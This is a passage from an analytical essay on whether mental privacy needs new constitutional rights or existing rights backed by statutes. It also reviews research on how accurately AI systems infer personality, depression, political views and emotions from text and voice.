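
Kerr was writing about how judges should read an old clause, whereas neurorights campaigners want legislators to draft a new one. In Chile, senators heard neuroscientists and lawyers before they voted, so the drafters had the expert help that Kerr thinks courts lack. His worry applies later, when judges interpret the clause. A judge hearing a case about the resignation software would have to understand why most of its flags are wrong despite its advertised accuracy, perhaps with only the two sides' briefs as a guide.

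Kerr's later book, *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, gives judges more specific advice. According to a review, *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, he would apply the older search rules to digital settings wherever possible. Solove would have courts state the principles and legislatures choose how to satisfy them. His model is the Wiretap Act, which Congress wrote a year after the Supreme Court explained what the Fourth Amendment required of wiretaps.

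### Who should settle a contested right

Even a court that understood the technology perfectly would, in Jeremy Waldron's view, be the wrong body to have the last word. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, objects to courts overriding laws that an elected legislature has passed. Courts usually gain that power when a country entrenches a right. Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, argues as follows:

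1. People who take rights seriously still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights require.
2. The community needs a decision that binds the losing side too.
3. A citizen on the losing side can fairly ask why these particular people made the decision, and why they gave no more weight to views like hers.
4. A legislature can answer that citizens chose its members in elections where every vote counted equally, and that the members then voted as equals.
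5. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but citizens mostly did not elect them, so a court has no comparable answer.

Mental privacy raises this kind of disagreement. Ienca and Andorno would sometimes allow compulsory brain scans under warrant, while Wolpe would never allow them. Both positions are reasonable and come from people who care about mental privacy. Waldron would let voters and their representatives choose between the two, and choose again later if they change their minds.

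Waldron also doubts that courts reason better than legislatures about rights. When British MPs debated a bill to liberalise abortion law in 1966, the debate filled about a hundred pages of the official record, and even opponents of the bill praised the quality of the discussion. The US Supreme Court's fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade* had only a few paragraphs on the moral questions. Waldron thinks judges spend so much time on texts and precedents because they need to show that they have the authority to decide. A constitutional right to protection of "brain activity" could likewise lead lawyers to argue for years about whether a voice recording contains information from the brain, and say little about whether an employer should know how its staff feel.

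Waldron supports individual rights. In an earlier article, *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights* (1993), he argued that someone can believe firmly in such rights without wanting a bill of rights that judges enforce. He wrote that taking part in democratic decisions on equal terms is itself a right, and that people lose some of it when judges take over decisions of principle.

Waldron limits his argument to countries where democratic institutions and courts are in reasonably good order, most people care about rights, and their disagreements are sincere. He allows that the United States may be an exception because of defects in its legislatures. Quintana's example of a dictatorship that issues biometric bracelets therefore does not refute his argument, and a dictatorship might ignore a constitutional clause anyway. Waldron also does not object to courts holding officials to the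 law, so a judge could stop the police from scanning suspects if no statute allowed it.

The best reply to Waldron's case for majority decision is that mental privacy helps keep democratic institutions working. A governing party that could estimate everyone's political views might frighten some citizens into silence, and the majority that gained from this would then decide whether to end it. Waldron could respond that people, including judges, also disagree about what democracy requires. But his case assumes that citizens take part on equal terms, and a citizen who is afraid to show dissent does not. The reply is strongest when governments infer political opinions. It is weak when a call centre scores its staff for cheerfulness, because nothing prevents those who lose the vote from campaigning to change the law.

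### Too many rights, too early

Bublitz objects to creating the five rights that Yuste's group promotes, because doing so would contribute to rights inflation. Human rights have political force because they are few and concern matters such as life, liberty and access to water. If every important interest becomes a human right, governments can more easily treat them all as rhetoric. Bublitz therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a new one.

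Bublitz argues that all five rights on Yuste's list fail Philip Alston's test for new human rights. Ienca and Andorno thought their own four proposals passed it. The rights to identity and free will are too vague to create identifiable duties. Mental privacy is precise enough but adds nothing, because the general right to privacy already implies it. The 1890 American article that made the right to privacy famous already referred to a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". Bublitz finds it hard to see which actual case would be decided differently under the new rights.

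New rights also have drawbacks. Strict limits on neural data could obstruct medical research, and strong mental privacy could keep useful evidence out of criminal trials. A legislature can amend an ordinary statute when such problems appear. Bublitz adds that scientists who advise lawmakers bear some responsibility for the resulting law, because lawmakers depend on them to separate present problems from forecasts and thought experiments. Girardi's exaggerated claims about neurotechnology suggest that the Chilean Senate needed more such help.

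The inflation argument succeeds only if a new right actually weakens the others. Bublitz presents this as a widely held fear but gives no case in which it happened, though the list of human rights has grown steadily for some 70 years, long enough for examples to appear. Bublitz also concedes that the rights in the French declaration of 1789, which Jeremy Bentham mocked as nonsense, became foundations of the modern system. The fear is more plausible for five new rights in a worldwide treaty than for one narrow clause in a single country's constitution, and Bublitz declines to judge whether Chile's amendment suited Chile. Bublitz also accepts that splitting a specific right off from a general one can sometimes be useful if there are compelling reasons.

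In February 2022, Bublitz guessed that neurotechnology would not cause widespread human rights concerns for another decade, which left time for debate. Nearly half of that decade has passed. If the guess was right, legislators should have used the time to prepare, since amending a constitution can take years.

The guess also concerned only brain devices. Elsewhere in the article, Bublitz asks what makes neural data special compared with search histories, phone location records or banking data, and answers, "Presumably, not much." That is a strong objection to a right that covers only the brain. It also weakens the case for waiting, because companies already hold people's search histories and can draw conclusions from them without a brain device.

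## The middle positions: existing rights, or a short principle backed by statutes

Bublitz thinks the general right to privacy already protects people from having their minds read. If that is right, courts can act without a new constitutional clause or a new statute. Other lawyers want the constitution to mention the mind, but only in a sentence or two, with everything likely to change left to statutes. Both positions are meant to keep the strength of a constitutional right without putting a definition in the constitution that will be hard to correct.

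### Why a new threat may not need a new right

Most new technologies threaten old interests in new ways. A drone that films someone's bedroom invades the same privacy as a man looking in from a ladder. The redundancy argument applies this reasoning to the mind. A manager who uses software to check an employee's emails for signs of depression wrongs her in much the same way as one who reads her diary, so one right should cover both.

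A separate constitutional right could leave people worse off. If the clause covers brain activity, a company's lawyer can argue that anything it omits, such as email, deserves less protection. Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* covers a 2025 debate at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet policy, where the panellist Zandonella argued that existing privacy rights are broad enough and that a new one could create legal uncertainty.

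Most scholars who rely on existing rights think that courts' current interpretations leave a gap, and that judges can close it by interpreting those rights in a new way. Ligthart and colleagues often hear in policy meetings that the current interpretations are adequate, but they rarely find that view in academic work.

Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, believes the international debate is nearly over. He lists an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council, the European Parliament's research service and the Council of Europe among the bodies that see no evident need for new human rights. He also noticed that the Neurorights Foundation had deleted from its website a mission statement calling for such rights. On its page about the United Nations, the foundation now says it aims to "clarify and further interpret international law".

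These bodies were considering human rights treaties, which already include privacy and freedom of thought, but some national constitutions do not include both. The US Constitution never mentions privacy, so the Supreme Court has had to derive the right from other provisions. A right to mental privacy might therefore be redundant in a treaty but add protection to some constitutions.

### What the older rights cover

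Of the existing rights, privacy offers the broadest protection. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects "private life", and the European Court of Human Rights interprets the phrase to include psychological integrity and mental health. Blasi Casagran concludes in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe* that taking brain data from someone against their will could breach Article 8 unless the state justified it. The court has not yet decided such a case. Because privacy is a relative right, the state would have a fair chance of justifying the interference.

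Article 8 can protect people from private parties indirectly, by requiring states to legislate. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a sixteen-year-old with a mental disability had been sexually assaulted. Dutch law did not let her father file the criminal complaint for her, and she could not file it herself. The court held that the Netherlands had violated her right to private life by leaving this gap. By the same reasoning, a government might have to legislate if employees had no remedy against software that scores their hidden emotions.

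Freedom of thought is absolute, but its scope is uncertain. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". Strapping a suspect into a scanner looks like compulsion, but a government that scores a citizen's old social media posts for disloyalty may learn just as much without compelling anyone. Blasi Casagran suspects that the gap in protection arises because courts do not recognise such acts as intrusions.

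The right to mental integrity is poorly suited to protecting people against AI inference of their mental states. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity by name, but courts have mostly applied the article to matters such as consent to medical treatment. Ligthart and colleagues model the right on bodily integrity, which protects people from interference with their bodies, but software that only infers mental states from a recording does not alter the mind.

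In some cases a more ordinary right may give enough protection. *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, an audit published by the Geneva Academy, lists workplace rights and protection against discrimination among the six areas most at risk. A rejected job applicant may find it easier to prove discrimination than to prove that her mental privacy was violated.

### India's ruling on brain tests

The rule against self-incrimination stops the state from forcing people to supply evidence against themselves, and it has already limited the use of a brain test in India. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes the test, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), which Indian police have used since the 2000s. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for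 signs that the suspect experienced the events.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court considered a related brain-wave test, the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, along with the polygraph and narcoanalysis (questioning someone under a sedative). Article 20(3) of the Indian constitution bars compelling an accused person "to be a witness against himself". In 1961 the court had allowed police to take fingerprints and handwriting samples because these do not convey what the suspect knows. In *Selvi* the judges decided that a brain test does convey the suspect's personal knowledge, as a spoken answer would, even if the suspect stays silent. They held that forcing any of the three techniques on a person was unconstitutional and also violated personal liberty under Article 21, from which Indian courts derive privacy. They extended that privacy to the mind.

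The constitution was sixty years old and did not mention brains. The judges' rule covered evidence from brain signals, pulse and skin measurements, and speech under the influence of drugs, because it depended on what the police were trying to learn. A clause protecting only brain activity would have covered one of these three techniques.

*Selvi* still allows a suspect to agree to a test before a magistrate, and some ask for BEOS in the hope of clearing their names. The results are not admissible on their own, but the court allowed prosecutors to use other evidence found through a voluntary test. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that investigators had used BEOS in hundreds of high-profile cases, although no Indian court officially accepts its results and a government-initiated committee had judged the technology inadequate. (The article is available in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Антиутопия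 близко* (2026).) The Supreme Court repeated the *Selvi* ruling in 2025, after a lower court in Bihar accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on everyone accused in one case.

### Cognitive liberty as a heading for old rights

*Selvi* dealt mainly with suspects. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Nita Farahany calls for something broader, a human right to cognitive liberty, by which she means self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. She would do this mainly by reinterpreting three existing rights. Privacy would expressly include mental privacy. Freedom of thought would protect people from having their thoughts intercepted, manipulated or punished. Self-determination, which in international law belongs chiefly to peoples, would also cover an individual's choice to see their own brain data or to alter their own brain. Treaty bodies such as the Human Rights Committee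 could adopt much of this as official interpretation, without states having to renegotiate a treaty.

The term "cognitive liberty" predates Farahany's use of it. According to Blasi Casagran, Boire used it in 2001 and Sententia in 2004, and Bublitz argued in 2013 for recognising cognitive liberty as a basic human right, nine years before he rejected the five neurorights.

Farahany treats freedom of thought as an absolute but narrow right, and mental privacy as a broad right that can be balanced against other interests. Like Muñoz, she therefore has to say which mental states count as thoughts.

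Bublitz asks which actual cases neurorights would change, and the same question applies to cognitive liberty. If the three updated rights already settle every case, grouping them under that heading would not change any court's ruling. The clearest difference concerns the freedom to use the technology. Ligthart and colleagues note that scholars have interpreted cognitive liberty to include control over one's own brain as well as protection from others. A user whose headset maker refuses to hand over her recordings could invoke that control, but a right that only protected her from intrusion would not help her.

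### The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested in 2021 that states consider updating existing human rights, according to a report to the UN Human Rights Council. In a report to the General Assembly dated 27 August 2026 (A/81/351), he applied existing human rights to neurotechnology in justice systems.

Police and courts could use such technology to determine truthfulness, assess mental capacity, understand intent and measure neurological damage, according to Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies Impacts on Civil Criminal Justice Systems* (2026). According to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler's research on neuroscientific evidence in law*, Guterres notes that Canadian courts have already considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases, including end-of-life decisions, without treating it as decisive.

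Guterres makes ten recommendations to states. As Inside BCI summarises them, states should prohibit the compulsory or coercive use of brain-based lie detection, of predictive applications and of decoding tools that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories". The ban on decoding tools would depend on what a tool is claimed to do, so prosecutors could not avoid it by arguing that the tool doesn't work. Courts should exclude neural data that officials obtained through torture or in violation of freedom of thought. He also sets stricter conditions for consent than *Selvi* does. A suspect should have an independent lawyer and be able to withdraw consent, and courts should examine any consent rigorously because people in custody are under pressure.

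He asks states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection too. One reason, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), is that governments could obtain recordings from a gaming or wellness headset and use them in court.

These measures combine prohibitions, rules of evidence and data protection, and most countries could adopt them by ordinary statute. They rest on familiar rights, interpreted broadly. Human rights advocates told The New York Times, in the article that ИноСМИ translated, that the report broadens the traditional understanding of freedom of thought. The recommendations do not bind governments, have no timetable and cover only neurotechnology.

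The Council of Europe is updating an existing treaty in a similar way. Its data protection convention, Convention 108+, requires explicit consent or another legitimate basis in law before anyone processes personal data. The Council's draft guidelines explain how to apply that requirement to neural data, where people can easily confuse consent to a medical procedure with consent to use the resulting recordings.

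### How far people can rely on judges

Courts have to wait for a case. The first of the appeals in *Selvi* dated from 2004, and the ruling came in 2010. In 2008, while the judges were still considering the appeals, a trial court in Pune convicted a student of murder based partly on a BEOS test. A higher court released her on bail later that year.

Courts in different countries also draw the line between physical evidence and testimony differently. The US Fifth Amendment and the Indian constitution use almost the same words to protect people from being forced to be witnesses against themselves. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that police could take a drunk-driving suspect's blood against his will, because blood is physical evidence and this protection covers only testimony. A brain recording is arguably both, since it measures the body to find out what a person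 knows. The Court remarked in *Schmerber* that a lie detector test may be an attempt to obtain testimony, which points towards the Indian answer, but it did not have to decide the question.

In a 2012 article, *Incriminating Thoughts*, Farahany criticised the distinction and proposed sorting evidence by whether it identifies a person, arises automatically, records something already stored (such as a document or a memory), or is a response the person utters aloud or silently. An image that a suspect's brain produces on recognising a murder weapon is hard to place even in her scheme, because recognition is automatic but depends on a stored memory. American courts have disagreed even about much simpler technology. In 2024 one federal appeals court held that forcing a man to unlock his phone with his thumb was not testimonial, and in 2025 another held that it was.

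A court can also remove a right it has read into a constitution. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court derived a right to abortion from a general guarantee of liberty, and it overruled that decision in 2022. A right to mental privacy based on a similar reading would face the same risk. Later judges can narrow an explicit clause too, but they cannot easily hold that the constitution contains no such right.

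### A short principle with statutes beneath it

The second compromise adds a sentence to the constitution, for example one guaranteeing everyone mental privacy and instructing the legislature to protect it. Ordinary statutes supply the detailed rules.

American prohibition combined a short constitutional principle with ordinary statutes. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and in 1919 Congress passed a statute that set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. By 1933 public opinion had turned against prohibition. In March Congress passed another statute that allowed beer of up to 3.2%, and Americans were drinking it legally in April. If the Eighteenth Amendment had specified 0.5%, they would have had to wait until the Twenty-First Amendment ended prohibition in December.

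Leaving the definitions to statute answers most of the rigidity argument, since a simple majority can correct a faulty one. But a legislature can also define the principle so narrowly that it protects very little. A parliament under pressure from employers could limit mental privacy to complete thoughts decoded from the brain, which would leave emotion scoring untouched. In most countries a court would then decide whether the statute complied with the constitution, so Waldron's objection to judges having the last word still applies, though they would have less to decide. Drafters could avoid that objection by making the principle a guide for legislators that courts cannot enforce, like the "directive principles" on social policy in India's constitution, but it would then be little use to anyone whose parliament ignored it.

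The EU protects personal data through a short principle backed by a statute. Article 8 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees data protection in three paragraphs, one of which requires an independent authority to oversee compliance. The General Data Protection Regulation sets out the detailed rules in 99 articles. Every member state would have to agree to amend the Charter, but not to amend the Regulation.

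Advice to European institutions now focuses on statutes. On 8 September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on combining neurotechnology with AI. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the statement's five recommendations, two of which concern legal form. The group wants EU data protection law to define and strengthen protection for neurodata and for inferences drawn from it. It also wants a "fitness check", a formal assessment of whether existing EU rules suit these systems. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that data rules alone are too narrow because companies reuse neurodata across devices, models and cloud services that fall under many areas of regulation.

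A rule that protects inferences as well as recordings goes further than a purely source-based rule. If a company deletes an EEG recording but keeps the conclusion that the person recorded is anxious, that conclusion stays protected. Conclusions drawn from other data would still depend on general data protection law.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on neurodata in October 2026 that included a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. In *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, LaCasse quotes OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki as saying that a "one-size-fits-all approach isn't likely to be effective", since firms collect and use the data in such different ways. The OECD's recommendations include common technical standards, better international cooperation, and regulations that clarify how the law classifies neurodata and who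 is responsible for it.

These arguments again support detailed rules, which a country can have alongside a constitutional principle. The World Economic Forum (2025) treats Latin American constitutional amendments, EU digital law and UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology as complementary. It says regulation should cover harmful inferences whatever the data source.

### Keeping the statutes up to date

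Putting the definitions in a statute helps only if someone revises it. A review clause requires the government or a regulator to report by a set date on whether the law needs changing. The General Data Protection Regulation requires the European Commission to report every four years, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need amendment. Legislators can still ignore the reports.

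A sunset clause goes further, because the law lapses on a fixed date unless its supporters get the legislature to renew it. In March 2020 an American surveillance power that let the FBI demand business records lapsed because Congress failed to renew it. If a ban on emotion scoring had a sunset clause, companies that wanted to score people could end the ban just by delaying its renewal. Sunset clauses make more sense for exceptions, such as a power to scan suspects, than for the protections themselves.

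Under delegated updating, the legislature writes a general test and a list of what it covers, then lets a regulator or minister amend the list within set limits without a new statute. The AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states' governments, but adding to the list of banned practices takes ordinary legislation. If a new kind of sensor turned out to reveal people's moods, regulators could impose testing and documentation duties fairly quickly, while a ban would take longer.

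Regulators can also update how they apply a general law. *Beyond Classification*, by the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall, reports that in February 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner added neural data to the personal information it generally treats as sensitive. This did not require a vote in Parliament. The British data protection regulator plans to consult on neurodata guidance in early 2027, according to LaCasse. Regulators can issue guidance quickly, but they can also withdraw it quickly.

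Delegation also assumes that the regulator knows the industry. Jared Genser, who advises the Neurorights Foundation, noted that the 16 firms in the OECD's study reported dealing with medical device regulators, while almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. A legislature could therefore give a privacy regulator strong powers over companies with which it has had little or no contact.

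### When the legislature does nothing

A short principle is weakest when the statutes do not follow. Chile's implementing bill is still unfinished, five years after the constitutional amendment.

Drafters can write a deadline for legislation into the constitution. South Africa's 1996 constitution gave parliament three years to pass laws on equality, access to information and fair administrative decisions. The president signed all three in the first days of February 2000, just before the deadline. Two of the provisions requiring these laws would have lapsed if parliament had missed the date, which presumably helped, although the new parliament was also unusually willing to put the constitution into effect.

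Courts can also apply a temporary rule when a legislature fails to pass a statute that the constitution calls for. Brazil's 1988 constitution gave public servants a right to strike under conditions to be set by statute, but Congress never passed one. In 2007 Brazil's Supreme Court temporarily applied the private-sector strike law to public servants. A mental privacy clause could include its own temporary rule. For instance, it could give any inference about a person's mental state the same protection as health data until parliament passes a better rule. Companies that disliked the temporary rule would have a reason to support passing the statute.

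## What AI can infer from text, voice and faces

A temporary rule that gave every inferred mental state the same protection as health data would cover estimates that vary widely in accuracy. A language model can now estimate fairly well how depressed someone is from a week of their conversations with a mental health app. Software that identifies the emotion in a stranger's voice still gets it wrong more often than not in everyday speech. Both results depend on how researchers decide which answers are correct.

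### What counts as the right answer

Developers test a system on people whose data they kept out of training, and compare its estimate for each person with a reference label that they treat as correct. Nobody can directly observe what another person feels, so the label is a substitute, either the person's own report, an annotator's opinion or a clinician's diagnosis.

Most studies of depression use self-reports, which are cheap to collect. The standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often people have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, and the answers add up to a score between 0 and 27. Researchers usually take 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. (The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts.) The PHQ-9 misclassifies some people. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome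 Instrument*, cite a pooled analysis that compared it with diagnostic interviews. It correctly identified 85% of the people whom interviewers judged depressed and correctly cleared 85% of the rest.

People also fill in forms carelessly. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) checked questionnaires from users of Ash, a mental health app. About 7% of the users had given the same answer to every question. A language model that compared the scores with the users' conversations found a contradiction in 10% of cases. Some apparent errors by a detector are therefore errors in the questionnaire scores used to judge it.

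Emotion labels are mostly other people's opinions, and people disagree. *Emozionalmente* is a collection of 6,902 Italian voice clips, each recorded to express a particular emotion. According to *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), single listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time, and the most common choice among five listeners matched it 79% of the time. All five agreed on only a quarter of the clips, even though the speakers were trying to convey the emotion.

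Experts disagree as well. In *VoiceNet* (2026), three experts judged whether a given emotion was present in a recording, across 40 emotions, and were unanimous on 32.7% of items. If they had decided by tossing coins, they would have been unanimous on about 25%.

A model trained on listeners' emotion labels learns to predict which label a listener would choose. That may suit a call centre that wants to know how its staff come across to customers, but it doesn't measure how the staff feel. Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that some of the disagreement between annotators would remain however many a developer hired. A model's high confidence in a label therefore doesn't establish what a particular person meant or felt.

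A diagnosis carries more authority, but each one takes a clinician's time, so the studies that use diagnoses tend to be small.

### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In an early test, Peters and Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without specially training them, to score these traits from users' archived Facebook posts. Horiuchi (2026) reports in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that the scores correlated with the users' own questionnaire results at .29 on average, and at .22 to .33 for individual traits.

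A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. At .29, the model's scores account for about 8% of the variation between people (.29 squared). If the model rates a job applicant as more extraverted than average, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that her questionnaire score is also above average is about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even if the model ranks her above 90% of people, there is about a one in three chance that her questionnaire score is below average.

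An employer who hired on that score would be choosing almost at random. A political campaign could still benefit from using it to tailor messages to a million people, because a small advantage adds up over that many messages and each wrong guess does the campaign almost no harm.

Later studies got better results by using richer material. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot reached a mean correlation of .443 when instructed to draw out information about personality, but .218 in more natural conversation. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score short video diaries and recordings of people speaking their thoughts aloud, from more than 160 participants. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on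 your mind*, the models' scores were often closer to people's self-ratings than ratings by their friends or family were.

Newer models do not always do better, though. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 adults, who spoke nearly 3,000 words each on average. When GPT-5 mini was simply asked for personality scores, their correlations with the participants' questionnaire scores were close to zero, with a best result of .158. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a slightly older model, by training it further on 80% of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. On the remaining 20%, about 100 people, its correlations reached .718 for conscientiousness and .631 for agreeableness. It could not predict openness, and two identical training runs gave .389 and .172 for extraversion.

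The correlation of .718 may overstate the model's accuracy. The participants came from five groups, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the interview questions differed between groups. A model could learn to recognise firefighters and guess their average score. The questionnaire was also unreliable, with only two items per trait. By the standard formula, even a perfect judge's ratings of conscientiousness would correlate with it at only about .83, so .718 is surprisingly close to the maximum. Zhu and colleagues caution that the pooled findings may not hold for any single population.

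Ordinary chatbot use reveals less than an interview, at least to simple models. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small text classifier to sort each person into one of three levels on each personality trait. For extraversion, the classifier improved most on the baseline, by 44%, with conversations about relationships and personal reflection. That gain is relative, so a classifier that started at one in three would reach only 48%. The highest accuracy for any trait was 61% (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*), and accuracy rose with the length of the chat history.

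### Depression

Two studies from 2026 estimated depression from conversations with chatbots and reached very different results. In one, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 people donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The 195 who scored 10 or more talked about mental health more often than the others (5.7% of conversations against 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. They also used "I", "me" and absolute words more.

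These differences between groups produced only a poor detector. The best model had an AUC of .591, meaning that a randomly chosen person with the condition had about a 59% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would give an AUC of .5, and a perfect detector would reach 1. When the model flagged someone, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for flagging people at random. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the method is too weak for screening. However, their best model only counted categories of words, so the result does not show how much a stronger system, such as a large language model that reads the conversations, could learn from the same histories.

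Tieleman and colleagues all work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, so they had access to conversations in which people often describe their mood and sleep. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, a freely available Chinese large language model, on 3,111 users who had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and added estimated scores for other users. The model then estimated the scores of 422 users it had not seen, from their first week of messages. Its estimates correlated at .67 with the questionnaire scores, and the AUC was .88. They list earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages with correlations between .29 and .39.

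Most people who sign up to a mental health app are struggling, and 82% of the users in the study scored 10 or more, so the model learned to predict symptoms. Of the 29 test users with minimal depression, it put only one in the right category and rated the other 28 as more depressed than they were.

As with employees who intend to resign, the rarity of depression lowers the share of a detector's flags that are correct. If an employer screened 1,000 staff, 100 of whom were depressed, it might use a detector with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of depressed people) and 80% specificity (it clears 80% of everyone else). The detector would flag 80 of the 100 depressed staff and 180 of the other 900, so only 80 of its 260 flags, about 31%, would be correct.

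The table applies the same calculation to this detector, to the PHQ-9 and to the two chatbot studies. (The specificity of the ChatGPT model follows from the figures that Sehgal and colleagues give.)

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are right if 10% are depressed | If 25% are | If 80% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 80% | 31% | 57% | 94% |
| PHQ-9, checked against interviews | 85% | 85% | 39% | 65% | 96% |
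| Language model on Ash conversations | 92% | 64% | 22% | 46% | 91% |
| Word counts on ChatGPT histories | 49% | 68% | 14% | 34% | 86% |

Among Ash users, 91% of the Ash model's alarms are right, but among office workers only slightly more than one in five would be. A vendor could truthfully quote the 91% figure alone. The calculation assumes that the detector works as well on people who never mention their mood, so its real performance could be worse. The two chatbot models were also trained to predict a questionnaire score, so they add their own errors to the questionnaire's.

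Even the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire would produce mostly false alarms among office workers. Doctors can accept this because they follow up a high score with a conversation, but an employer who sees only a flag on a dashboard doesn't have that check.

Accuracy can also differ between groups. One of the earlier Facebook studies used a model trained on White participants. According to Tieleman and colleagues, the correlation was .39 for other White participants and .13 for Black participants.

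### Political views and intentions

What people write about other subjects can reveal their political opinions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two sets of American users. One set was 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and the other was nearly 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic community. The models had no special training for the task.

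The results are F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases, and random guessing would score about .5 here. GPT-4o scored .685 on Debate.org and .799 on Reddit using only texts that were not about politics, compared with .750 and .829 using texts that were. Avoiding the subject therefore gave people only limited protection. On Debate.org, what people wrote about religion revealed their political leanings almost as much as what they wrote about politics. Texts about sport, music and fashion revealed less, although the models used words such as "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla" as clues.

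Much of the accuracy came from combining many weak guesses. GPT-4o scored .606 from a single Reddit text on a non-political subject. It scored .799 when the researchers combined the guesses for each user and kept only those the model was most confident about. A company with years of someone's posts could do the same and ignore anyone the model was unsure about. It would then make far fewer mistakes than the model's average accuracy suggests.

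These users were easier to classify than most people because Debate.org users had named a party, Reddit users had earned approval from fellow partisans, and the test left out independents. But the test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model might do better. Human readers averaged 85% accuracy on samples of the Reddit users' comments, which suggests that the comments contained clues the model missed.

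Evidence on intentions is much thinner. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites recent systems that predict a user's next actions and goals from observations of their activity. Researchers can check a prediction about behaviour by waiting to see what the user does, but this is an imperfect test of whether the system identified an intention. If software correctly infers that an employee plans to resign, but she stays because she gets a pay rise, the prediction counts as an error.

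### Voices

AI has become better at recognising emotion in everyday speech, though from a low level. Researchers used to rely on recordings of actors, whose emotions are easier to recognise. A 2025 competition used natural speech from podcasts and attracted 93 research teams, according to its organisers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The test set had 3,200 clips spread evenly over eight labels, including anger, fear, contempt and neutral, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. A system that beat more than 95% of the entries had an F1 score just above .4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best team in a similar contest a year earlier had reached about .35.

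The competition was easier than real use in one respect. At least five annotators labelled each clip, and the organisers excluded clips from the test if the annotators could not agree on them (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, 2025). A call centre has to score every call, including those that would puzzle a human listener.

In a small test outside competitions, *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) compared three open-source models on 65 recordings from a Chinese spine clinic. All three were right on 35 recordings and wrong on 24. Two of the models were right and wrong on exactly the same recordings, so a clinic would have learned nothing by using one to check the other. On a measure that gives rare emotions more weight, the models scored 38% to 39%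 for patients' relatives but 11% to 13% for patients.

Models that detect depression from the voice can work well in the clinic where they were trained and much worse elsewhere. A German team trained a model at a hospital in Aachen that separated patients diagnosed with major depression from healthy volunteers with an AUC of .93. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, then tested models trained on the Aachen recordings at a second clinic, in Oldenburg, and the AUC fell to .63. Some measures of voice quality differed between patients and volunteers in opposite ways at the two clinics. In one task, depressed patients had shakier voices than healthy volunteers in Aachen but steadier ones in Oldenburg, which the researchers attribute to recording conditions. The two clinics had only 135 participants in total.

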